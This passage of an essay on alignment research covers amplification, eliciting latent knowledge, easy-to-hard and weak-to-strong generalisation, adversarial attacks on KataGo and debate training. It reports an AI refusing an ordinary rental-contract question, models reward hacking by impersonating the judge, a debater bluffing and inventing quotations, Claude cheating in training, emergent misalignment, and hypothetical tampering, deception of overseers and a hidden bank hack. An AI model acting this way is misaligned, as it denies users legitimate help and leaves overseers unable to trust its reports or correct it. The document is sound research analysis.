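Asking for a program removed the failure but also changed what the test measured. Solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online, so a model may remember the program and leave the recursion to the computer. For this reason, Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools, though someone who wants the puzzle solved would. In a question tree, a program can handle the parts with exact rules, but not judgements such as whether a cheaper bus network is worth longer waiting times.

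All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether the frontier models of 2026 would still fail to write out the moves by hand.

### Calling copies at test time

A system can also keep the decomposition at run time, as the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues do. A program stores the long text, and the model writes code that splits the text and passes the pieces to other model calls.

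In a task called OOLONG-Pairs, the model has to compare nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the list directly, and 43.9 when the list was stored in a program, even without calling other models. Allowing one, two and three levels of calls raised the score to 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0. GPT-5 had no further training for this task, so the improvement came from running the decomposition.

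The benefit of more levels depended on the task. On questions about large collections of computer code, the score rose from 62 with one level to 66 with two, then fell to 58 with three. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so the differences between neighbouring levels are not very certain. Three levels is also far fewer than the 20 in the tree with 3.5 billion leaves.

To test recursion under tighter control, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The task was to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Here, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. They trained one model that used a separate context for each sub-problem and another that read the whole calculation, both on calculations of up to 595 tokens.

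| Length of the calculation | Separate contexts | One long text |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 595 tokens | 99.6% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |
| 1 to 1.25 times the limit | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

At one and a half times the limit, the accuracy of the model that read everything was already close to the 10% it could get by guessing a digit. When Yang and colleagues trained the models on at most ten levels of recursion and tested them on deeper calculations, that model's accuracy fell more gradually, while the model with separate contexts stayed accurate.

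The drop to 76.4% in the last row came where some of the sub-problems were longer than any in training. Recursion breaks a long problem into shorter ones, but the model still has to solve those well. The theoretical guarantee that Yang and colleagues prove likewise covers only sub-problems that appeared in training, wherever they occur in a larger calculation.

Larger language models show a similar pattern. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short texts with reinforcement learning and tested it on longer ones. In one task, the training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two hidden items to find, while the test texts had two to four million tokens and eight items. In the other five tasks, the test texts were two to 16 times as long as the training texts.

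The plain model often earned higher rewards than the recursive system during training but improved less on the long texts. The recursive system learned more slowly, and its results on long texts stayed close to its results on short ones. A system that could write code but not call other models also did well on tasks that code could solve, such as following links through a graph, but it fell behind when every passage needed a judgement about its meaning.

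The recursive system also transferred best between subjects. One version was trained to find texts with a similar writing style, then tested on finding analogous mathematics problems. Another was trained on opinions in tweets, then tested on finding errors in transcripts of conversations with language models. In both cases, the method of working through a collection stayed the same and only the judgements about each item changed.

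These tests mostly made the tree wider, not deeper. The recursive system used one level of calls, so a text 64 times as long meant more pieces on that level, each about as hard as before. A question that splits through 20 levels needs correct answers to new kinds of sub-question, and success on longer texts is only indirect evidence that a model can give them.

### Which experiments can tell the explanations apart?

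High accuracy within the training range can't show which rule a model has learned. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model has to recognise strings of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and it trains on every string of up to four characters. Only two of those strings qualify, 01 and 0011. A model that memorises only these two gets a perfect score in training but rejects every longer string that qualifies.

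Testing longer problems exposes this, but only if the experimenter knows what was in the training data. Nobody outside the company knows that for a commercial language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi yet failed at an 11-move River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. Experimenters can control the training data by training a small model from scratch, but that model will be much weaker. Inventing new puzzles for a large model also helps, although they may still resemble old ones.

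To identify which wrong rule a model was following when it failed on longer problems, Yang and colleagues planted false clues, such as an intermediate value that always equalled the final answer in training. The model that read the whole calculation got every answer right while that clue held. When the clue stopped holding, it was right 7.0% of the time and gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The model with separate contexts, which had no access to the value, scored 87.3%.

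Five other clues, such as whether the answer came at an odd or even position in the text, gave similar results. A model that had learned the real rule would have ignored all of them. But the experimenter has to think of a clue before testing for it, so passing such a test shows only that the model doesn't rely on the clues that were planted.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much explicit decomposition contributes to success by comparing GPT-5 with and without calls to other models. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* found that, on the task where the correct label of each passage was known, individual calls were about equally accurate on training and test problems. The main model's instructions on long texts also closely resembled ones that had worked on short texts. These two findings suggest that the system was reusing familiar steps, not that the underlying model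 had become better at long texts.

For amplification, the informative test would compare X with the amplified system on problems deeper than any in training. If both were right, X would have learned a rule that extends to deeper problems. If only the amplified system were right, X would still need the tree at run time. If the amplified system also failed, the fault would lie in how H's questions were split or in the sub-answers, which the experimenter could check one by one.

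All these designs need the correct answers to the deep problems, so researchers have run them on arithmetic, puzzles and searches through labelled text.

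## Does training on questions people can check carry over to those they cannot?

People can label only the nodes they can judge. An unchecked question may be harder for a person to judge without being deeper in the tree, so this problem is separate from generalising to deeper questions. Many rules give the same answers on the checked nodes but different answers elsewhere.

### Two rules with the same record

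The two most important of these rules are "give the true answer" and "give the answer a person would accept". Suppose a model is answering questions about a planned bus network, and we somehow know the true answer to each one.

| Question | Can a person check it? | True answer | Answer a person would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does route 12 stop at the hospital? | Yes | No | No |
| Do the ten construction bids add up to the stated total? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
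| Do two buses ever need the same bay at once? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the 5,000-page cost model leave out a major expense? | No | Yes | No |
| Will this design still be the cheaper one in 30 years? | No | No | Yes |
| Did someone alter the passenger counts before the city received them? | No | Yes | No |

Only the first three questions have labels, and both rules get all three right. There are eight ways to answer the other three, all consistent with the labels. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the last two columns agree on every question that people judge correctly. The learning theory doesn't help either, because its guarantee covers only questions drawn from the training distribution, and both rules satisfy it.

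*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show, and the AI picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences would look good only because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. So the developers train an extra component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

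The labels come from scenarios that people fully understand, such as one where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only in obvious ways. Two kinds of reporter can do equally well on these scenarios. What Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator puts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. If a stronger AI later tampers in a way that no person would notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

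We cannot tell whether a model is honest by asking it. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe, so it says yes when asked if it is completely honest.

In amplification, the same thing can happen at any node, because wherever H would accept a wrong answer, that answer becomes X's training target.

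### Why human mistakes make it worse

If people never mislabel anything, the human simulator and the direct translator fit the training data equally well, and it is unclear which one training would produce. If people do make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because only it reproduces those mistakes.

A rough calculation shows how strong this preference could be. Suppose people label 10,000 questions and get 100 wrong, always for predictable reasons such as trusting a confident tone. A learner that prefers the shortest overall description of its data could use the true rule plus a list of which 100 labels are exceptions, which takes about 800 bits. A rule that predicts the mistakes needs no list, so the learner would prefer it even if it were up to about 800 bits longer than the true rule. If the mistakes were random, the rule could not predict them and would lose this advantage.

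Real training does not select rules strictly by description length, and either rule might be easier for a network to learn. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor already represents what is going on and translating that may be the natural way to answer. They reject the method because they want one that works in the worst case, and they drop a proposal as soon as they find a coherent case in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that failure is possible but do not establish how likely it is.

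### Labelling harder questions

One remedy is to collect labels for cases that would fool an ordinary observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive other people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer gets the label wrong. But a reporter could instead learn to copy a more thorough observer who checks all 100, and it would still miss an attack that no person could have thought of.

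Another remedy is to give the people AI assistance, including amplification and debate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that both methods work, but still find a gap, because ordinary training might discover something about the world with far fewer resources than any process that also explains it to people. In their example, a network that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could take far more resources to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. A model may then be able to reach an answer without being able to produce the tree of explanations under it.

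Irving's views seem to have moved in this direction. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he said he expected that a very smart person with a better way to answer a question would have some way to explain it to him. By 2026 he had co-founded Resolution, which researches the alignment of superintelligent AI. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people and models often guess an answer using heuristics and produce the reasons afterwards, and that a very strong model might be able to explain only part of why something is true.

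Developers could also penalise the human simulator directly, without changing the labels. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A human simulator that always reports an intact diamond would score badly. But a reporter could avoid the penalty without being any more honest, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the situations that fit the video to describe.

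### Experiments from easy to hard

Researchers have tested transfer from easy questions to hard ones by holding back the answers to the hard ones during training. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college-level subjects. They trained open models of up to 70 billion parameters on the easy questions, which usually gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones. Easy data could be the better choice, because hard questions cost more to label and their labels contain more mistakes.

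In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to evaluate solutions to competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty. The evaluator learned from human-supervised solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, then scored attempts at levels 4 and 5. A model with 7 billion parameters that trained against this evaluator solved 34.0% of a 500-problem test. A model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% when the evaluator helped select an answer from 1,024 attempts. The test mixed all five levels, so these figures overstate success on the hard problems alone. The evaluator's transfer to harder problems is encouraging for debate, where a model trained on human verdicts has to judge exchanges that no person has read.

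Later results are more mixed. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) graded the difficulty of questions in six data sets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, leaving out human opinions. They found that transfer between levels was often limited, and that neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent gains across the whole range. Part of the earlier success may therefore depend on what counts as hard, since a college physics question that is hard for most people may be easy for a language model that has read the answer many times.

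### Learning from a weaker supervisor

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of a human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they separately trained the same large model on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the large model scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the large model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

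They tried this on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. On the language tasks, the largest student typically recovered about 25% of the gap when trained by the smallest supervisor. This rose to nearly 80% when training also encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors and more than 40% when the supervisor was close to them in strength. On the chatbot task, which is the most like real supervision, students usually recovered about 10%.

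These experiments come closer to the human-simulator problem than easy-to-hard tests do, because the supervisor is sometimes wrong and the student can do better by disagreeing. The student did not simply copy its supervisor. But Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's errors were for their students. The internet contains vast amounts of text in which people make characteristic mistakes, and very little about the mistakes of a particular small network.

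The student also benefits from knowing things the supervisor doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that these differences account for much of the student's gain, and that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike. Suppose one model is wrong on 20% of questions and a second on 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2%. If the second model errs only where the first does, both are wrong on 10%, so comparing their answers could miss errors on five times as many questions.

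### What an answer key can and cannot test

An expert wrote down the answer to every hard question in these experiments, so an expert would accept the true answer. A model that learned to say what a well-informed person would accept would therefore pass the tests by Hase, Sun and their co-authors as easily as one that learned to tell the truth. Good transfer rules out a model that imitates a poorly informed person, but it doesn't distinguish between the two columns of the bus-network table.

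A language model may also have seen the answers to the hard questions, or very similar ones, during pretraining, so training on easy questions may only have to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results. If no person has ever answered a question correctly, the pretraining text contains no right answer for that training to bring out.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) imitated the problem better in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* by deliberately creating a difference between truth and belief. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the question, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the true answer from the model's internal activity, and measured how reliably a probe ranked true statements above false ones. On this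 measure, the best kind of probe recovered 89% of the difference between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than any it had trained on.

So a model can keep a usable representation of the truth while giving Bob's answers, and a probe trained on easy cases can often find it. This is evidence against the worst version of the human-simulator problem. But the researchers designed Bob's errors, and they had also trained the same model to give correct answers when the prompt contained a different name. Neither is possible for a fact about transistors that people have no concept of.

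### Judging the rule instead of the answers

Christiano proposed choosing between rules that fit the labels equally well by having people assess the rules themselves before anyone relies on them. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, using labelled dog photographs in which every husky is standing on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" fits the labels, and so does "it is a husky if the bottom half of the picture is white". A network might learn either rule, but people who have never heard of huskies would find the first much more sensible.

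The method looks for a written rule, z, with the highest value of

log prior(z) + the sum, over all labelled photographs, of log P(label | photograph, z).

The prior is how plausible people find the rule before seeing the labels. P is the probability that a person using the rule would give the label to that photograph. Since people can't assess every candidate rule and every photograph, the method trains models to imitate both kinds of judgement. A search then finds the best rule, and people use it to label some of the new photographs, including huskies on grass. A final model learns from these labels and labels the rest. That model still imitates people, but those people have the rule in front of them, and it trains on the same kind of photographs as it will label in use.

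Suppose people consider the dog description 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. If both fit the photographs equally well, the description's score is 1,000 times the snow rule's. But if the snow rule gives the correct label of a blurred photograph a probability of 90% and the description gives it 50%, that photograph improves the snow rule's relative score by a factor of 1.8. Twelve such photographs are enough to reverse the result, because 1.8^12 is about 1,157. A convenient correlation can therefore outweigh human judgement about rules if it predicts enough labels.

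A bigger difficulty is the length of the rule. Barnes points out that writing down everything a vision model knows about images would take an extremely long text. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year gets through 30 million words, so a rule of three billion words would take a century to read. She suggests using amplification or debate to help people consult it. But then whether the rule is sensible becomes a question with its own tree of sub-questions, most of which nobody will read. Searching for the best long text is also hard, because small changes in wording don't provide a gradient for training to follow.

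Some knowledge may not fit into words. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label photographs from written instructions, calculating edges pixel by pixel. The task becomes much easier if the person can use a network whose parts carry notes, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears". The instructions would then consist of the network and its notes. People would have to check the notes, because a snow detector labelled "husky detector" would do as well as a real one on the training photographs. They might notice the mistake if the detector responded to snow even when there were no ears, tail or fluffy coat. Such checks are hard to imagine for a network that predicts protein folding, because people don't know what its sensible parts would be.

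Christiano and colleagues also object that the rule that predicts best might not use human concepts. In the vault example, people could receive a model of the room that predicts the video accurately but has no parts corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". They would still not know whether the diamond was there. To find out, they would have to work out how the model relates to their own concepts, which is close to the problem they started with.

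### Can good judgement survive in small questions?

People's good judgement might also be lost earlier, when the tree breaks a task into pieces. Wei Dai raised this concern with Christiano in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Christiano hoped that amplification would preserve corrigibility, which Dai describes roughly as being helpful and keeping the user in control. Christiano had proposed giving the person at each node only small inputs, partly because a long input has more room for something that might manipulate them. He accepted that such an overseer would be "only able to respond to the billion most common queries".

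Dai compared this to translation. Good translators know far more than they can explain, and they use that knowledge when they read a whole sentence. If each person in the tree sees only a fragment, much of that knowledge goes unused. Dai thought the same applied to understanding what someone means and noticing what they would object to. If a user asks such a system to make money, it might secretly hack into a bank without detecting that this was against the user's morals.

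Christiano classed that as a failure of competence, and a fairly easy one to avoid. He would have called the system incorrigible if it had hidden the hack because it knew the user would stop it. He thought training could prevent such deliberate evasion more reliably than it could prevent mistakes. A system that did not resist correction might then improve, because people could fix its mistakes. He suggested that there might be a "basin of attraction" around good behaviour, so that a system that started close enough would move closer.

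The sub-questions need to be chosen carefully. Asking for the fastest way to make the user some toast invites an answer that ignores everything except speed. Christiano preferred a question that also asked about the drawbacks of each method. He conceded that good behaviour at every node did not guarantee good behaviour overall, since a large organisation of well-meaning people can still pursue the wrong aims.

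Some of the disagreement arose because Dai used "corrigibility" differently from Christiano, as Dai later noted. But his doubt about small questions still applies to language models, in a changed form. A current model understands ambiguous sentences before anyone trains it to split questions, so it doesn't have to rebuild that skill from fragments. However, the skill then comes from ordinary training on human text, not from the small, checked steps that were supposed to make the system safe. Dai had asked what amplification would add if the important abilities had to come from elsewhere.

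### How far to trust generalisation

Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, already disagreed about this when they worked together at OpenAI. By Irving's account, which is the only source for this exchange, Amodei thought in 2018 or 2019 that if you trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would generalise. Irving expected something to change as models passed human level, and pointed out that none of the training data came from beyond that point.

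He gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still avoided racism when answering questions but readily wrote racist poems. The model had learned something closer to "don't be racist when answering questions" than "don't be racist", and the two rules had produced the same behaviour until it started writing poetry.

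His interviewer, Tom Reed, replied that Sparrow was a weak model by current standards, and that a far more capable one would surely apply the rule to poetry. Irving agreed that better models probably generalise better, but thought developers were relying on this too much. He had recently asked Anthropic's Claude Fable an ordinary question about his rental contract, and it refused, apparently mistaking the request for a cyberattack.

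Neither story is strong evidence. Sparrow was too permissive in an unfamiliar setting and Claude was too cautious in a familiar one, and a single refusal could have come from a separate safety filter rather than the model's own judgement. Reed's reply also has a weakness, because a more capable model will better understand what people mean by racism but will also better predict what its supervisors will accept. Capability helps a model follow either rule in the bus-network table, but it doesn't determine which one the model follows.

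Amodei's published views are more cautious than the position Irving remembers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he wrote with Chris Olah and others, lists unfamiliar conditions among the main causes of accidents and gives the example of a cleaning robot whose habits are safe in an office but dangerous in a factory. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that generalisation across huge numbers of training environments has repeatedly proved mysterious and hard to predict. He makes this point mainly against people who claim to know from first principles that powerful AI will seek power. He also describes a case in which Claude cheated in training after developers had told it not to, then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Telling it that cheating was acceptable in those environments solved the problem.

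Amodei proposes training a model's character and values, explaining the reasons for them, and looking inside the model for signs that something has gone wrong. He hopes a coherent character will extend to new situations better than a list of rules would. There is some evidence that training can affect character as a whole. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selection of unrelated questions. This effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

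Irving sees both hope and concern in results like this. He told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had recently found that good behaviour spreads similarly. If a model's traits are linked, developers might not have to train each one separately. But the links come from human text, and Irving expects them to change as models surpass human level. Strong training can also disrupt them. He cited UK AISI work in which training models to be consistent accidentally made their written reasoning harder to follow, while gentler training avoided the problem.

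Irving and Amodei may agree more than the blackboard story suggests. Irving does not expect anyone to specify a superintelligent system's goals precisely in time, so he also hopes for something like Christiano's basin, in which a model that is good enough helps to supervise its successors and errors shrink. They disagree about how much evidence the behaviour of current models gives that such a basin exists. AI companies mostly study the question with the strongest models they have. Irving wants to add mathematical models of the superhuman case and small experiments that recreate a specific obstacle, such as a supervisor that can't find the flaw in an argument.

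## What do game programs and trained debaters do off the familiar paths?

Part of the 2018 case for debate came from Go. AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, although its games covered almost none of the possible positions. If a program can play well in positions it has never encountered, debaters might likewise argue well in branches that nobody has read. This comparison is less reassuring now that researchers have found Go positions that superhuman programs misjudge badly. A few experiments have now tested trained language models in debate, but most used only new questions of a familiar kind.

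### How AlphaZero values a position it has never met

A Go board has 361 points, and each is empty, black or white. That allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172, though not all of them are legal. A billion games of 300 moves each would contain at most 3 × 10^11 positions, so a program cannot learn Go by storing positions and their values.

AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes in a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. The network starts out random. Before each move, the program runs a search of many visits. Each visit starts from the current board and follows moves that have done well so far or that the search has hardly tried. When a visit reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program averages that estimate into every position along the way. After a fixed number of visits, the program plays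 the move it has visited most.

After the game, training brings the network's move preferences closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The next search then starts from a better network. New positions share shapes and tactics with old ones, so this training also improves the network's estimates for positions outside the training games.

Search can also correct the network. If the network overrates a position, looking a few moves ahead may lead to boards where the loss is obvious, and the average falls. But the network also supplies the estimates for those later boards and steers the search towards moves it rates highly. If it makes the same mistake about every board along a line of play, the search may not reveal the mistake until it is too late to matter.

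### Beating a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and others looked for mistakes like this in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo used one visit per move (almost no search), and 973 out of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

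The attacker is a weak Go player that amateurs can beat. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounding that ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. Human experts can copy some of these attacks.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Against an updated network from May 2023, the original attacker won 118 of 2,000 games at one visit, and none of 400 when the network searched. But after further training, a version of the attacker won 47% of its games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

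Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

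| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
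| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network is already superhuman at 64 visits. Most of the attacks also needed little computation compared with KataGo's training. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from taking one back. This attack needed 6% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the separate attacker in the table needed less than 5%.

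The nine-round defence gives the clearest evidence that KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring rather than rings in general. With a modest amount of search, each new version usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the separate attacker, which had never played any of the intermediate versions, still found a ring that worked. To a person, the rings differ only in details such as size, position and the shape of the group inside, and all are about equally easy to defend against.

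The separate attacker in effect tested the defended program on a held-out branch, and the program failed at 512 visits. It did much better at 4,096 visits, so search made up for some of what the network had not learned. However, the last attacker in the series still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strengths and habits may never be pushed to explore the positions that both misjudge. They suggest training against more varied opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks with less computation. In their nine-round procedure, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

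### What carries over to debate

Irving and his co-authors argued that one game between strong players is evidence about the moves they rejected. This inference fails for the ring attack. If a ring appears in a game between two copies of KataGo, both overrate it, so neither tries to capture it. The game's result is therefore weak evidence about whether the ring was safe.

Debaters are often two copies of one model too. This keeps them equally strong but also gives them the same blind spots. If a false claim looks sound to both copies, Bob will not challenge it, and it can survive any number of training debates. Irving and colleagues mentioned that training against a pool of earlier versions could keep debaters from forgetting how to expose lies. They noted that the first version of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, trained this way, while later versions did not. But such a pool might not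 help with a blind spot the model has had from the start.

In some ways debate is harder to secure than Go. An attacker in Go has to find a weakness in the other player, because the rules determine who won, but a debater can also exploit weaknesses in the judge. Anyone who looks at a captured ring can see that KataGo made a mistake, whereas people may never discover a successful lie in a debate.

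Other differences are more favourable to debate. The Go attacker chose half the moves, starting from an empty board. In the original proposal, users could take Alice's answer after training without running a debate, so an outside attacker could influence the answer only through the question or its accompanying documents. Language models also start from a vast amount of human text, which describes many tricks and fallacies, while AlphaZero started from only the rules. The ring is a mistake that amateurs quickly learn to avoid, and a model that had read about it might avoid it too. But Tseng and colleagues point out that language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them.

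### The pixel game

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that received only four or six pixels of each image, all from the pen stroke. Two players saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The player whose digit the judge then rated more likely won.

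When the pixels were random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels and 48.2% from four. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, but Irving and colleagues tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. Without this commitment, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The honest player could reveal only pixels from the stroke, so it could not show that part of an 8 was missing.

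The experiment shows that honesty has an advantage in this game when both sides play well. It doesn't show that a trained debater would find the honest moves on a new image, because the players were not trained. They searched each test image directly, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move and full access to the judge. Irving and colleagues describe this as modelling debaters with "no generalization error". The judge did have to generalise, to new images and from random pixels to pixels the players chose.

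A 2026 follow-up tested how much of the benefit came from having an opponent. It compared debate with a single agent that chose all the evidence for its own answer. The judge saw four of the 36 cells in each image and had at first trained only on random cells. As the single agent's search improved, its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the images, because it got better at finding misleading cells. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level, but it was never more than three points higher than the accuracy from averaging the judge's output over all possible sets of four cells.

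When the judge also trained on the cells that the agents chose, debate had no clear advantage over the single agent. So in this game, the opponent seems mainly to have protected a judge that had not trained on selective evidence. As in 2018, the agents searched each image instead of using a learned skill that could fail on a new one.

### Training language models to debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work with language models. Khan and colleagues (2024) had positive results when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A 2024 paper by Kenton and others had more mixed results when the debaters had no such advantage. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters by self-play on reading questions with two possible answers, assigning them the wrong answer half the time, and reported that the training made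 the judge more accurate.

In the new experiment, researchers at Google DeepMind studied what happens to the debaters over a long period of training. Alice solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob wrote a short critique of each solution. The same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both roles. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

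In a comparison run, Alice trained without Bob, which is ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). She soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The two-point gain from adding Bob is small, but the stability could be more valuable, because on a task without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training to avoid a collapse.

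Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward for attacking them, and late in training he rarely conceded. In early trials with no length limit, his critiques grew longer and longer, and he won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him little room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, Bob bluffed and invented quotations. When they rewarded him for persuading the normal judge of the true verdict, he improved only slowly, although he could learn to recognise correct solutions when that was his only task.

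Kenton and colleagues randomly split one collection of problems into two halves, one for training and one for testing, so the results cover new questions of a familiar kind, but not another subject, harder mathematics or longer debates. The gap between training and test rewards was much smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it came from correct answers, and the researchers don't know why. The smaller gap isn't necessarily a good sign, because a trick that impresses the judge may carry over to new problems more easily than a method of solving them.

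They also looked for the cycles of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about. They paired each player with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training and saw no clear cycling. But these opponents all came from the same run. In Go, someone found the remaining weaknesses by training a new attacker against the finished program.

Other results from 2026 are less favourable. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and others trained debaters in a similar way and found that Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob increasingly misled the judge with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that study were too easy for the model. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) found no benefit from competition. The competitive version won 28 blind comparisons, lost 29 and tied nine. On another measure,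 an apparent gain of 29% across 18 cases reversed when the sample grew to 29 cases.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. Both players started from the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Alice split the claim that a particular answer was correct into parts, Bob estimated how likely each part was to be true, and Alice chose which part to split next. When the splitting ended, a stronger model checked the remaining claim several times and took a majority vote.

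Training lasted up to 100 rounds. Bob learned every round from the stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims, and Alice trained with reinforcement learning every fifth round. Neither improved reliably. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, Alice's reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did not do clearly better.

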